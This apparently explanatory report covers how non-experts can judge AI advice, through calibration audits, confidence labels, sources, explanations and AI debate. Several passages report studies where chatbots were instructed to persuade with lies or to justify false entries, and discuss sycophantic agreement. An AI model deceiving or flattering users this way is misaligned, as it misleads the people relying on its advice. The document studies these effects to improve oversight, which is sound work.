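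In the first experiment, participants followed the more accurate advisers more, even if they never learned the correct answers. They could do this because accurate people tend to agree with one another. If a participant is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a two-option question they agree with probability

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

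The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong.

| How often the participant is right | Agreement with an 80% accurate adviser | Agreement with a 60% accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |

Agreement is most useful on questions the participant usually gets right. Pescetelli and Yeung therefore proposed that people give more weight to agreement and disagreement when they are confident. An adviser who contradicts something a person is sure of loses more trust than one who contradicts a guess. This works if the person's confidence is a good guide to accuracy, as it generally is for dots. A person who is guessing learns nothing about the adviser from agreement. And when a common misconception makes the person usually wrong, the better adviser will agree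 less often.

This helps explain why students in the chatbot experiments couldn't identify the unhelpful adviser without feedback. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. Every adviser agreed with two of the four answers, so students couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one by counting agreements. Their own confidence would have been a poor guide too, because 45% of the answers that participants had rated at least 90% certain were wrong.

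Judging by agreement also fails when the adviser makes the same mistakes as the person. In the second dots experiment, one adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80%, because she usually repeated the participant's errors. The first adviser agreed with about 79% of the participant's correct answers and 17% of the wrong ones, so her agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. The second agreed with 79% of the correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.94, so her agreement should have made participants slightly less confident.

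Participants without feedback said they had more trust in the advisers who agreed with them, and their ratings showed no preference for accurate advisers. Accuracy still had some effect on how they revised their answers, but agreement had a larger one. Participants with feedback trusted accurate advisers more, though they still gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them.

In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but they differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants most trusted the adviser who agreed mainly when they were already confident. With feedback, they preferred the one who supported their correct answers when they were unsure. The second adviser was more useful, because people who are already sure gain little from hearing that they are right.

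The same tendency affects whom people ask. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 people in the final analysis, that used the dots task and questions about the dates of historical events. Participants tried two advisers and then chose between them. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely. Jaquiery and Yeung also warn that people will trust an adviser too much if it tailors its advice to what they already believe.

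A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong. The councillor can remove this cause of false agreement by not stating her opinion when she asks a question, but that would not help if she and the model had both picked up the same outdated legal limit.

### How far the experiments apply

Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade people and allowed it to lie, so their results don't show that people accept 89% of the false claims they hear from chatbots. People who were guessing about a physics question, and who knew from everyday use that chatbots are often right, had some reason to follow this one. If an ordinary adviser is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and its errors are independent, four wrong answers in a row should occur only once in 10,000 sets of four. Such a run is much more likely when an adviser is weak on a whole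 class of questions, so the results are more relevant to that kind of adviser.

The conversations were also short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and the researchers measured participants' beliefs immediately afterwards. Most participants were students at one US university, and nobody earned more for correct answers. People might be more careful with a £4 million decision, and over months of use they could learn things that they do not learn from five conversations.

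Biswas and colleagues did pay a bonus for good performance and used a broader group of adults. But their AI gave scripted answers instead of holding a conversation, and its 30% accuracy on grammar was below the 50% expected from guessing whether each sentence was correct. Participants also saw the right answer after every round. Programmers who run their code may get feedback that quickly, but the councillor usually won't. The dots experiments gave people hundreds of judgements to learn from, and the advice was a single sentence that made no argument.

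Some evidence suggests that people can do better. In an experiment from 2000 that Jones and colleagues discuss, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people could judge advisers without feedback when the advice was a date. Somebody who doesn't know when the United States adopted its constitution can still see that 1450 is absurd. People can't spot ignorance this way when a question has only two options. The councillor might notice if the adviser priced the new pipes at £4,000, but probably wouldn't if it said £4 million when the true cost was £9 million.

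People may also become more selective when they can check an AI's answers. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite 2023 research in which users verified an AI's answers, then accepted some and rejected others. Instead of trusting the AI at one fixed level, these users came much closer to judging each claim separately.

Their own experiment suggests that people don't always credit an AI for a success they can see. They asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some cases missed an invalid choice. The error lowered trust in the adviser even though the final schedule was always correct, but watching an AI catch it did not raise trust in the AI. Participants dealt with the AI through the adviser, so they may have held the adviser responsible for the whole result.

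Being able to check some answers can also create misplaced trust in others. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, which found that trust can spread from the stages of a task that people can evaluate to those they can't. Confirming the 1938 date in the archive could therefore make the councillor more confident in the five-year forecast.

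## What confidence labels, sources, explanations and debate do for non-experts

A chatbot's makers can supplement an answer with a confidence label, a link to a source, an explanation, or a second AI that argues the other side. These additions might make trust in one claim less likely to carry over to others. Any of them might help the councillor tell true claims from false ones, or might only make her more or less willing to believe whatever the adviser says.

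Suppose she judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones, first unaided and then with two different aids.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Aid A | 90 | 57 | 1.1 |
| Aid B | 90 | 30 | 1.8 |

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two effects. In its simplest version, each claim gives her an impression of how true it seems, and she accepts the claim if that impression is above her cut-off. Her impressions of true claims and of false ones form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations:

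d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Unaided, her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Aid A leaves it there, so all it has done is lower her cut-off. Aid B improves her judgement.

Her overall accuracy could hide this difference. If 900 of 1,000 claims were true, she would judge 780 claims correctly with no aid and 853 with Aid A, although she would be no better at spotting errors. A fair test of an aid therefore needs separate rates for true and false claims.

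### Wording and length

Most users never see a model's internal probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured two resulting gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than readers' confidence does. An adviser could narrow the calibration gap by sounding more doubtful about everything, but to narrow the discrimination gap it has to sound more doubtful about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

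The researchers asked 301 US adults to estimate how likely AI answers were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, where people without training usually do about as well as they would by guessing. A version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right.

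In the second experiment, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, with three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Readers responded to the confidence wording, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Matched wording therefore did what Aid B does, though it can only convey the information in the model's confidence.

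The choice of questions probably made both results look larger. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. Hedges could also help participants more than they would with an adviser that is 95% confident in nearly everything. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers thinks developers can train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, but in these experiments the researchers used prompts to match the explanations to the models' confidence.

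### Labels and percentages

A confidence label influences people whether or not it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw an AI's answer and a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and they could then change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. On eight of the 20 puzzles, the label matched the truth, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the AI showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five, its confidence was moderate.

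Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels matched the correctness of the advice, and by 2 points when the labels were reversed. Wrong advice labelled as confident led more participants to give up a right answer. Correct advice labelled as uncertain helped little, because participants who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

Only eight of the 15 high and low labels were accurate, so the labels were almost useless for deciding which advice to take, but participants followed them anyway. Fregosi and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without labels, so they could not measure whether labels helped overall. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, and good advice may have been easier to recognise on the puzzles with accurate labels.

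People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more exact than labels. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 discussed mock-ups of confidence displays in hour-long interviews. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If the adviser gives the pipe-laying date with 85% confidence, a councillor who reads this as "85% likely" may still visit the archive, but one who reads it as "already checked" probably won't.

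The researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the AI's sources. Only 14 people said they always checked, and 39 said they never did.

In the experiment that followed, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, on caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. It came with no indicator, a high or low confidence label in one of two designs, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

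| Among participants who saw a confidence indicator | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Answer was right | 3.77 |
| Answer was wrong | 3.62 |
| Indicator showed high confidence | 3.77 |
| Indicator showed low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence indicator and the correctness of the answer had similarly small effects on people's ratings. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, and the indicator had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so it shifted trust up or down without helping anyone spot an error. The wrong answer about a drug recommended a starting dose five times the correct one. Participants were warier of medical answers in general, including the correct ones.

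After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right, and the differences in trust between types of indicator disappeared. This is weak evidence against the indicators, because even a perfect confidence score would become redundant once people knew the answer. The small effect before participants found out is more relevant to a lay overseer, who may never learn whether an answer is right. That effect might have been larger if participants had had to act on the answer, or had seen enough answers to learn how reliable the labels were.

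Trust fell furthest after confident errors, and Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots used for finding information should err on the side of caution. But the logic puzzles show that if a label understates the adviser's confidence, people will reject more of the adviser's true claims.

### Warnings and highlighting

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every claim, so it can't help the councillor decide which ones to doubt. At most it can raise her cut-off. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people respond to AI errors while trying to get something done, and includes experiments suggesting that a notice may not do even that. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a message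 that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but specific false statements from an AI influenced them as much as before.

The most direct comparison in the review is an experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025). They gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions from a law school admission test and on estimating quantities from images. Some participants saw a permanent disclaimer. Others saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, meaning following good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. Highlighting, for example, made people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. In some groups, participants became more confident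 after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the AI.

Highlighting should in principle be more useful than a disclaimer because it marks specific words. However, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A highlight on "approximately" in the cost estimate would do little to help the councillor judge the £4 million figure.

More specific warnings have worked better. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI tended to fail. In three tasks, these descriptions helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. A note that the adviser often underestimates the cost of digging up streets would give the councillor a reason to doubt one of the five claims without making her doubt the other four. Someone would first have to collect the adviser's record on such estimates.

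Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most experiments measure only whether people relied on an answer. When a warning fails, people may not have doubted the claim, may have doubted it without checking it, or may have checked it and missed the error. If the councillor already doubts the cost estimate but does not know how to check it, another reminder to be careful will not help.

### Passages from the source, or an explanation from an AI

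Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three ways to help people check an AI's answers. Their 162 participants read tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Each table listed the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. For example, one entry gave Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study done in Scotland.

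One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's wording, and a third saw another AI's explanation. The researchers reported how often each group accepted an entry and how often its judgements were right. Because 30% of the entries were false, those two figures can be used to estimate how often each group accepted true entries and how often it accepted false ones.

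| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| True entries accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False entries accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ (calculated) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

People given explanations were the fastest and were as sure of their judgements as the other groups, but they missed about 60% of the errors. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, because the explanation group made up for most of its missed errors by accepting nearly every true entry.

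The explanations seem mainly to have lowered people's cut-off, since d′ was similar in all three groups. (The 1.8 is rough, because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a rate near 100%.) Compared with the full article, the passages saved people time and made them somewhat more sceptical, but didn't make them better judges either.

Whether a lower cut-off does harm depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If each group had kept the same acceptance rates when half the entries were false, the explanation group would have been right only 69% of the time, compared with 82% for each of the others. With only 10% of entries false, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the passages, but it would still have missed 60% of the errors. Explanations could therefore be the worst option for a councillor who stands to lose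 far more from one false claim about lead than from a wasted trip to the archive, even when they produce the highest overall accuracy.

The three aids led to about the same accuracy for entries about places and technologies, but for lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than those with the full article. A reader can check "Scotland" against one sentence, but checking a summary of the main finding may require reading several paragraphs, which is harder than accepting the summary.

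Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the passages or the full article. But they rated their trust in the AI that had filled in the table at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 in the passage group and 4.1 in the full-article group. Irons and colleagues suggest a cycle in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI must be accurate, and then check less carefully.

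The researchers had told the AI that wrote these explanations to justify each entry, whether true or false, although it sometimes objected to a false one anyway. They told participants only that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants therefore had reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion, even though the AI had been instructed to agree. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped them more.

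### When people can also open the evidence

The explanation group in that experiment could not open the article. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), everyone could open the evidence, and explanations did no measurable harm.

The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. For each claim they saw an AI's verdict of true or false, with a certainty percentage, and could click to read the two documents the AI had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Participants then chose between using the verdict, which was wrong half the time, and doing more research.

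| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and d′ works out at about 1.0 in every group. People who read explanations opened less of the evidence, apparently without judging any worse. Some said the explanations exposed mistakes in the AI's logic, which they could see because the explanations quoted the documents.

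The researchers reasonably conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI's output successfully, but the experiment had no comparison group without the evidence. "Successfully" is also generous, since people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. They used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below, although in these eight claims high certainty went with wrong verdicts as often as with right ones.

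All but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence, perhaps because it was one click away on the same screen. People are much less willing to follow links. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They still relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The researchers had picked good sources, so participants may have learned something from the names alone. Explanations without sources made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers.

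### Why evidence and argument have different effects

An explanation helps someone judge a claim only if a false claim would have come with a worse explanation. Suppose an AI can write a convincing justification for 98 out of 100 true answers and 85 out of 100 false ones. A convincing justification is then only about 1.15 times as likely for a true answer as for a false one (a likelihood ratio of 98 ÷ 85), so it should hardly change anyone's mind. If a search finds a passage that clearly supports the answer for 80 out of 100 true answers but only 10 out of 100 false ones, finding such a passage has a likelihood ratio of 8. An AI could argue fluently that the study took place in Alberta, but an article about Scotland would contain no passage that places it there.

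Irons and colleagues offer a second reason, from research on people who work with automated systems. Automation usually improves people's work when it gathers information, but when it also recommends a decision, it brings new risks because people stop following the details and become worse at noticing when the system fails. The passages only gave people information, while the explanations gave them a conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues add a third reason, which is that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

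All three reasons depend on people being able to inspect the evidence and understand it. A source that nobody opens can still raise trust, but it doesn't help anyone check the claim. In the screenshot experiment, participants trusted answers with plain source icons more than answers with percentages, even though they could not open the sources. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was respectable. Such readers would probably trust an adviser that invents precise statistics.

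An explanation can also be evidence if the reader can check its steps. In experiments where people solved mazes with AI advice, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance. Anybody can trace a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. If the adviser explains the £4 million as 8 kilometres of pipe at £500 a metre, the councillor can check the multiplication and look up the length of the pipes. She can't check the £500 as easily, but she can ask a contractor about it.

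### Hearing two AIs argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If so, the judge could learn from which arguments survive rebuttal, even without knowing the subject. By the reasoning above, though, debate should do little good, because it gives a non-expert more arguments without adding evidence.

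Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. They wrote pairs of opposing statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Some participants chose the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements, an arrangement called consultancy. The AI argued for the true statement in half of these sessions.

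| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In a debate, an AI argues each side, so trusting AI more doesn't help a judge choose the right answer. Any rise in accuracy must come from something else. Hearing one AI argue made people more confident but no more accurate, which agrees with the earlier finding that a chatbot is almost as persuasive when arguing for a false answer as for a true one.

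However, the 16-point rise overstates what the debate achieved, because the debate group started well below 50% and would have risen to 50% even if the arguments had merely confused people into guessing. Only the part above 50% suggests that people could tell which side was right. The percentages are consistent with a group of just 92 people, and a group that size would score 57.6% or more by guessing about 9% of the time. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between the two final figures could also be due to chance.

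The evidence is stronger when it includes the people who read a debate before discussing it with others. Across both sets of participants, 61.3% of the choices made after a debate were correct, which guessing would very rarely produce. The judges also had some idea of when they were right, since 75% of the choices they rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were correct. Those choices made up about a quarter of the total.

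Debate seems to help people, but a judge who is right 61% of the time still gets almost two in five questions wrong. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements that the debaters argued for, and no expert checked them. A debater trained to win might defend the false side better.

Earlier experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped both human and AI judges under similar conditions. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that AI judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

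This suggests a way to reconcile debate with the pattern for evidence. Debate may help most when it brings out facts the judge did not have, and an opponent has a reason to bring out facts that an advocate would omit. An AI arguing that the pipes can stay has no reason to mention the latest lead readings, but its opponent does. If neither AI knows the readings, the councillor will hear two well-written arguments that leave them out.

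### Several judges, and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the choices of several people who read the same debate. With simple voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each person's stated confidence worked best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. If one person backed the true statement with a confidence of 90 and two backed the false one with 30 and 40, the true statement would win the weighted vote by 90 to 70 but lose a simple vote.

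Having judges vote after a debate helps only if the debate leaves them more often right than wrong. With three independent judges, the majority is right 64.8% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident judges were more often right, which was not true of the students who answered the tricky physics questions.

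Discussion did not make groups more accurate. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Three councillors who read the same debate would do as well if they wrote down their votes and their confidence without discussing it.

Having another AI judge the debate would be cheaper, and many plans for training AI systems by debate rely on this. The results were much less consistent for AI judges than for people. These figures are for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

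| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were too large to attribute to chance. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve, and all but Gemma still ended up more accurate than the human judges. Judges that start out wrong are a better test. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. The models may have kept the false belief partly because they were told to play a role, though the same instructions allowed them to change their minds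 if the debate gave them good enough reasons.

Like any group, panels of AI judges were less reliable when their members made the same mistakes. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% in panels of three that had to reach a consensus. It rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models with different personas. Panels of seven copies of the same model did no better than panels of three.

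## How a non-expert can test reliability estimates and act on them

The councillor can test whether the claims the adviser makes with 95% confidence are true 95% of the time. She can do this without understanding water pipes if she has a list of what the adviser has told her, a way to pick claims from it at random, and someone competent to check the ones she picks.

### An audit with 40 checks

The audit has five steps:

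1. Log every claim when the adviser makes it, with its type, its stated confidence and the version of the model. After six months, the councillor has 200 claims. Of these, 140 are facts, such as dates, legal limits and citations, and 60 are cost estimates for small jobs that contractors have since finished. For simplicity, suppose that the adviser gave every claim a confidence of either 95% or 70%.
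2. Sort the claims by type and confidence, which here makes four groups.
3. Use a random number generator to draw ten claims from each group. Where possible, take only one claim from any answer, because errors in the same answer often occur together.
4. Give the 40 claims to people who can judge them, such as an archivist and a quantity surveyor, without the confidence scores. Agree beforehand what counts as true, for example that a cost estimate must be within 20% of the final bill.
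5. Compare the share of true claims in each group with the stated confidence.

| Type of claim | Stated confidence | Claims logged | Claims checked | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 95% | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Facts | 70% | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost estimates | 95% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost estimates | 70% | 40 | 10 | 5 |

In total, 27 of the 40 claims (67.5%) were true. This understates the adviser's accuracy, because cost estimates make up half of the sample but only 30% of the log. Weighting each group by its size gives (100 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.5) ÷ 200 = 76%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The average stated confidence was 85%, which is within that margin, so the audit cannot show that the adviser is overconfident overall.

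The audit does show that the adviser is overconfident about costs. If 95% of its confident cost estimates were correct, five or more errors in ten checks would turn up in only about one audit in 16,000. The true share of correct estimates could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the councillor knows that the 95% is wrong but has only a rough idea of the right figure. She would get a steadier figure by shrinking the audit result towards the record for all cost estimates.

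The checkers should not see the confidence scores, because they might look less carefully for errors in a claim marked 95%. They also need to be competent. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that online research made people checking GPT-4's answers more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

An AI can do the first round of checking, but it makes mistakes too. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence another model had given them. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, but when the researchers checked those 20 by hand, 15 were either supported or impossible to settle from the article. The final count was 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 undecided, so the share of true claims could be from 83% to 95%, depending on the undecided ones. The researchers rechecked only the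 claims marked as contradicted, so any false claim that Sonnet had marked as supported still counted as true.

### Reading the results

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence along the bottom and the share of true claims up the side. A perfectly calibrated adviser's points lie on the diagonal. After weighting, 83% of this adviser's 95% claims and 65% of its 70% claims are true, so both points lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. A separate diagram for cost estimates would be flat at 50%, because half of those estimates are true whatever confidence the adviser states.

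The Brier score can be split into parts that measure calibration and discrimination separately. Let w be the share of claims at each confidence level, c the stated confidence, s the share of those claims that are true, and a the share of all claims that are true. Then

Brier score = sum of w(c − s)² − sum of w(s − a)² + a(1 − a).

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.833)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.65)² | 0.0092 |
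| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.76)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.76)² | 0.0081 |
| Score for saying 76% every time | 0.76 × 0.24 | 0.1824 |
| Brier score | 0.0092 − 0.0081 + 0.1824 | 0.1835 |

The adviser's stated confidence carries some information, but the adviser is overconfident enough that the councillor would have done marginally better by assuming 76% for every claim. If she reads "95%" as 83% and "70%" as 65%, the score improves to 0.174. If she ignores the stated confidence and assumes 87% for every fact and 50% for every cost estimate, it improves to 0.153. For this adviser, the type of claim is a better guide than the stated confidence. However, she calculated these corrections from the same 40 checks she used to score them, so they will probably help less with new claims.

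### How many checks are enough

Suppose the councillor checks 30 claims and finds no errors. An adviser that was wrong 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing this test, so a perfect result just rules out an error rate above 10% with the usual 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n.

| Checks without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
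|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One error in 30 checks would raise the limit to about 15%. Small audits are good at exposing large faults, such as the confident cost estimates, but they can't show that an adviser almost never errs.

A random sample of claims is a better guide to the adviser's error rate than the claims that look wrong. Suppose that 48 of the 200 claims are false (24%), and the councillor checks only the 40 that look suspicious to her and finds that 20 are false. If she takes these 40 as typical, she will think the adviser is wrong half the time. If she assumes that she has caught every error, she will think it is wrong 10% of the time. Either way, she will have missed 28 false claims that looked convincing, and she is most likely to act on those.

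She can still check suspicious claims, as long as she records the results separately. If she also draws 20 of the other 160 claims at random and finds 4 false, she can estimate that 20% of the 160, or 32, are false. Adding the 20 errors she has already found gives 52, or 26% of all 200 claims, which is close to the true rate.

### Tests that need no correct answers

The councillor can test a claim more cheaply by asking the adviser about it in several ways, each in a new conversation.

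| Test | What a failure shows | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in different words | The answer or its confidence depends on the wording | An error that the adviser makes however she asks |
| Ask whether the opposite is true | At least one of the two answers is wrong | A false claim whose opposite the adviser rejects |
| Ask neutrally, then as a supporter, then as an opponent | The adviser is being sycophantic | An error that has nothing to do with her opinion |
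| Present the claim as someone else's | The adviser was more confident because the answer was its own | An error that it accepts from anyone |

Small changes in confidence are normal. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their request for a confidence score, the score changed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. A fall from 95% to 50% would be a much clearer warning.

The negation test is the only one of the four that can prove an error. If the adviser agrees that the town laid its pipes before 1950, and in another conversation agrees that the town laid them in 1950 or later, one of those answers must be false. The two claims have to be exact opposites. "The water will exceed the limit within five years" and "the water will stay well below the limit for five years" would not work, because both are false if the lead level ends up just under the limit.

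Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this idea to measure errors that two models share. They tested 15 open models on pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. Anyone can count these six contradictions without knowing the right answers, and they prove that the models share at least six errors. In the other four pairs, the models' answers are consistent, so this test can't distinguish them from correct answers.

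After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the question set. The negation test is least useful for the most consistent advisers, because a model that rarely contradicts itself will pass almost every time, whether or not its answers are true.

The councillor usually learns more when a claim fails a consistency test than when it passes. Suppose 95% of an adviser's true claims pass, but so do 60% of its false ones. If she was 80% confident in a claim, a pass should raise her confidence only to about 86%, while a failure should lower it to 33%.

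She can also ask for the best argument on each side before deciding. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

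People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answers. Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, but it also made people less willing to follow the model in general, and the probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate overall. Reading both is probably most worthwhile when the councillor already has a reason to doubt the adviser, such as its poor record on costs.

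Some participants exposed the model's errors. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation.

### Second opinions from other models

Asking another company's model can catch an error that one adviser repeats, but it works less well than it seems to because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options,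 pairs among 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

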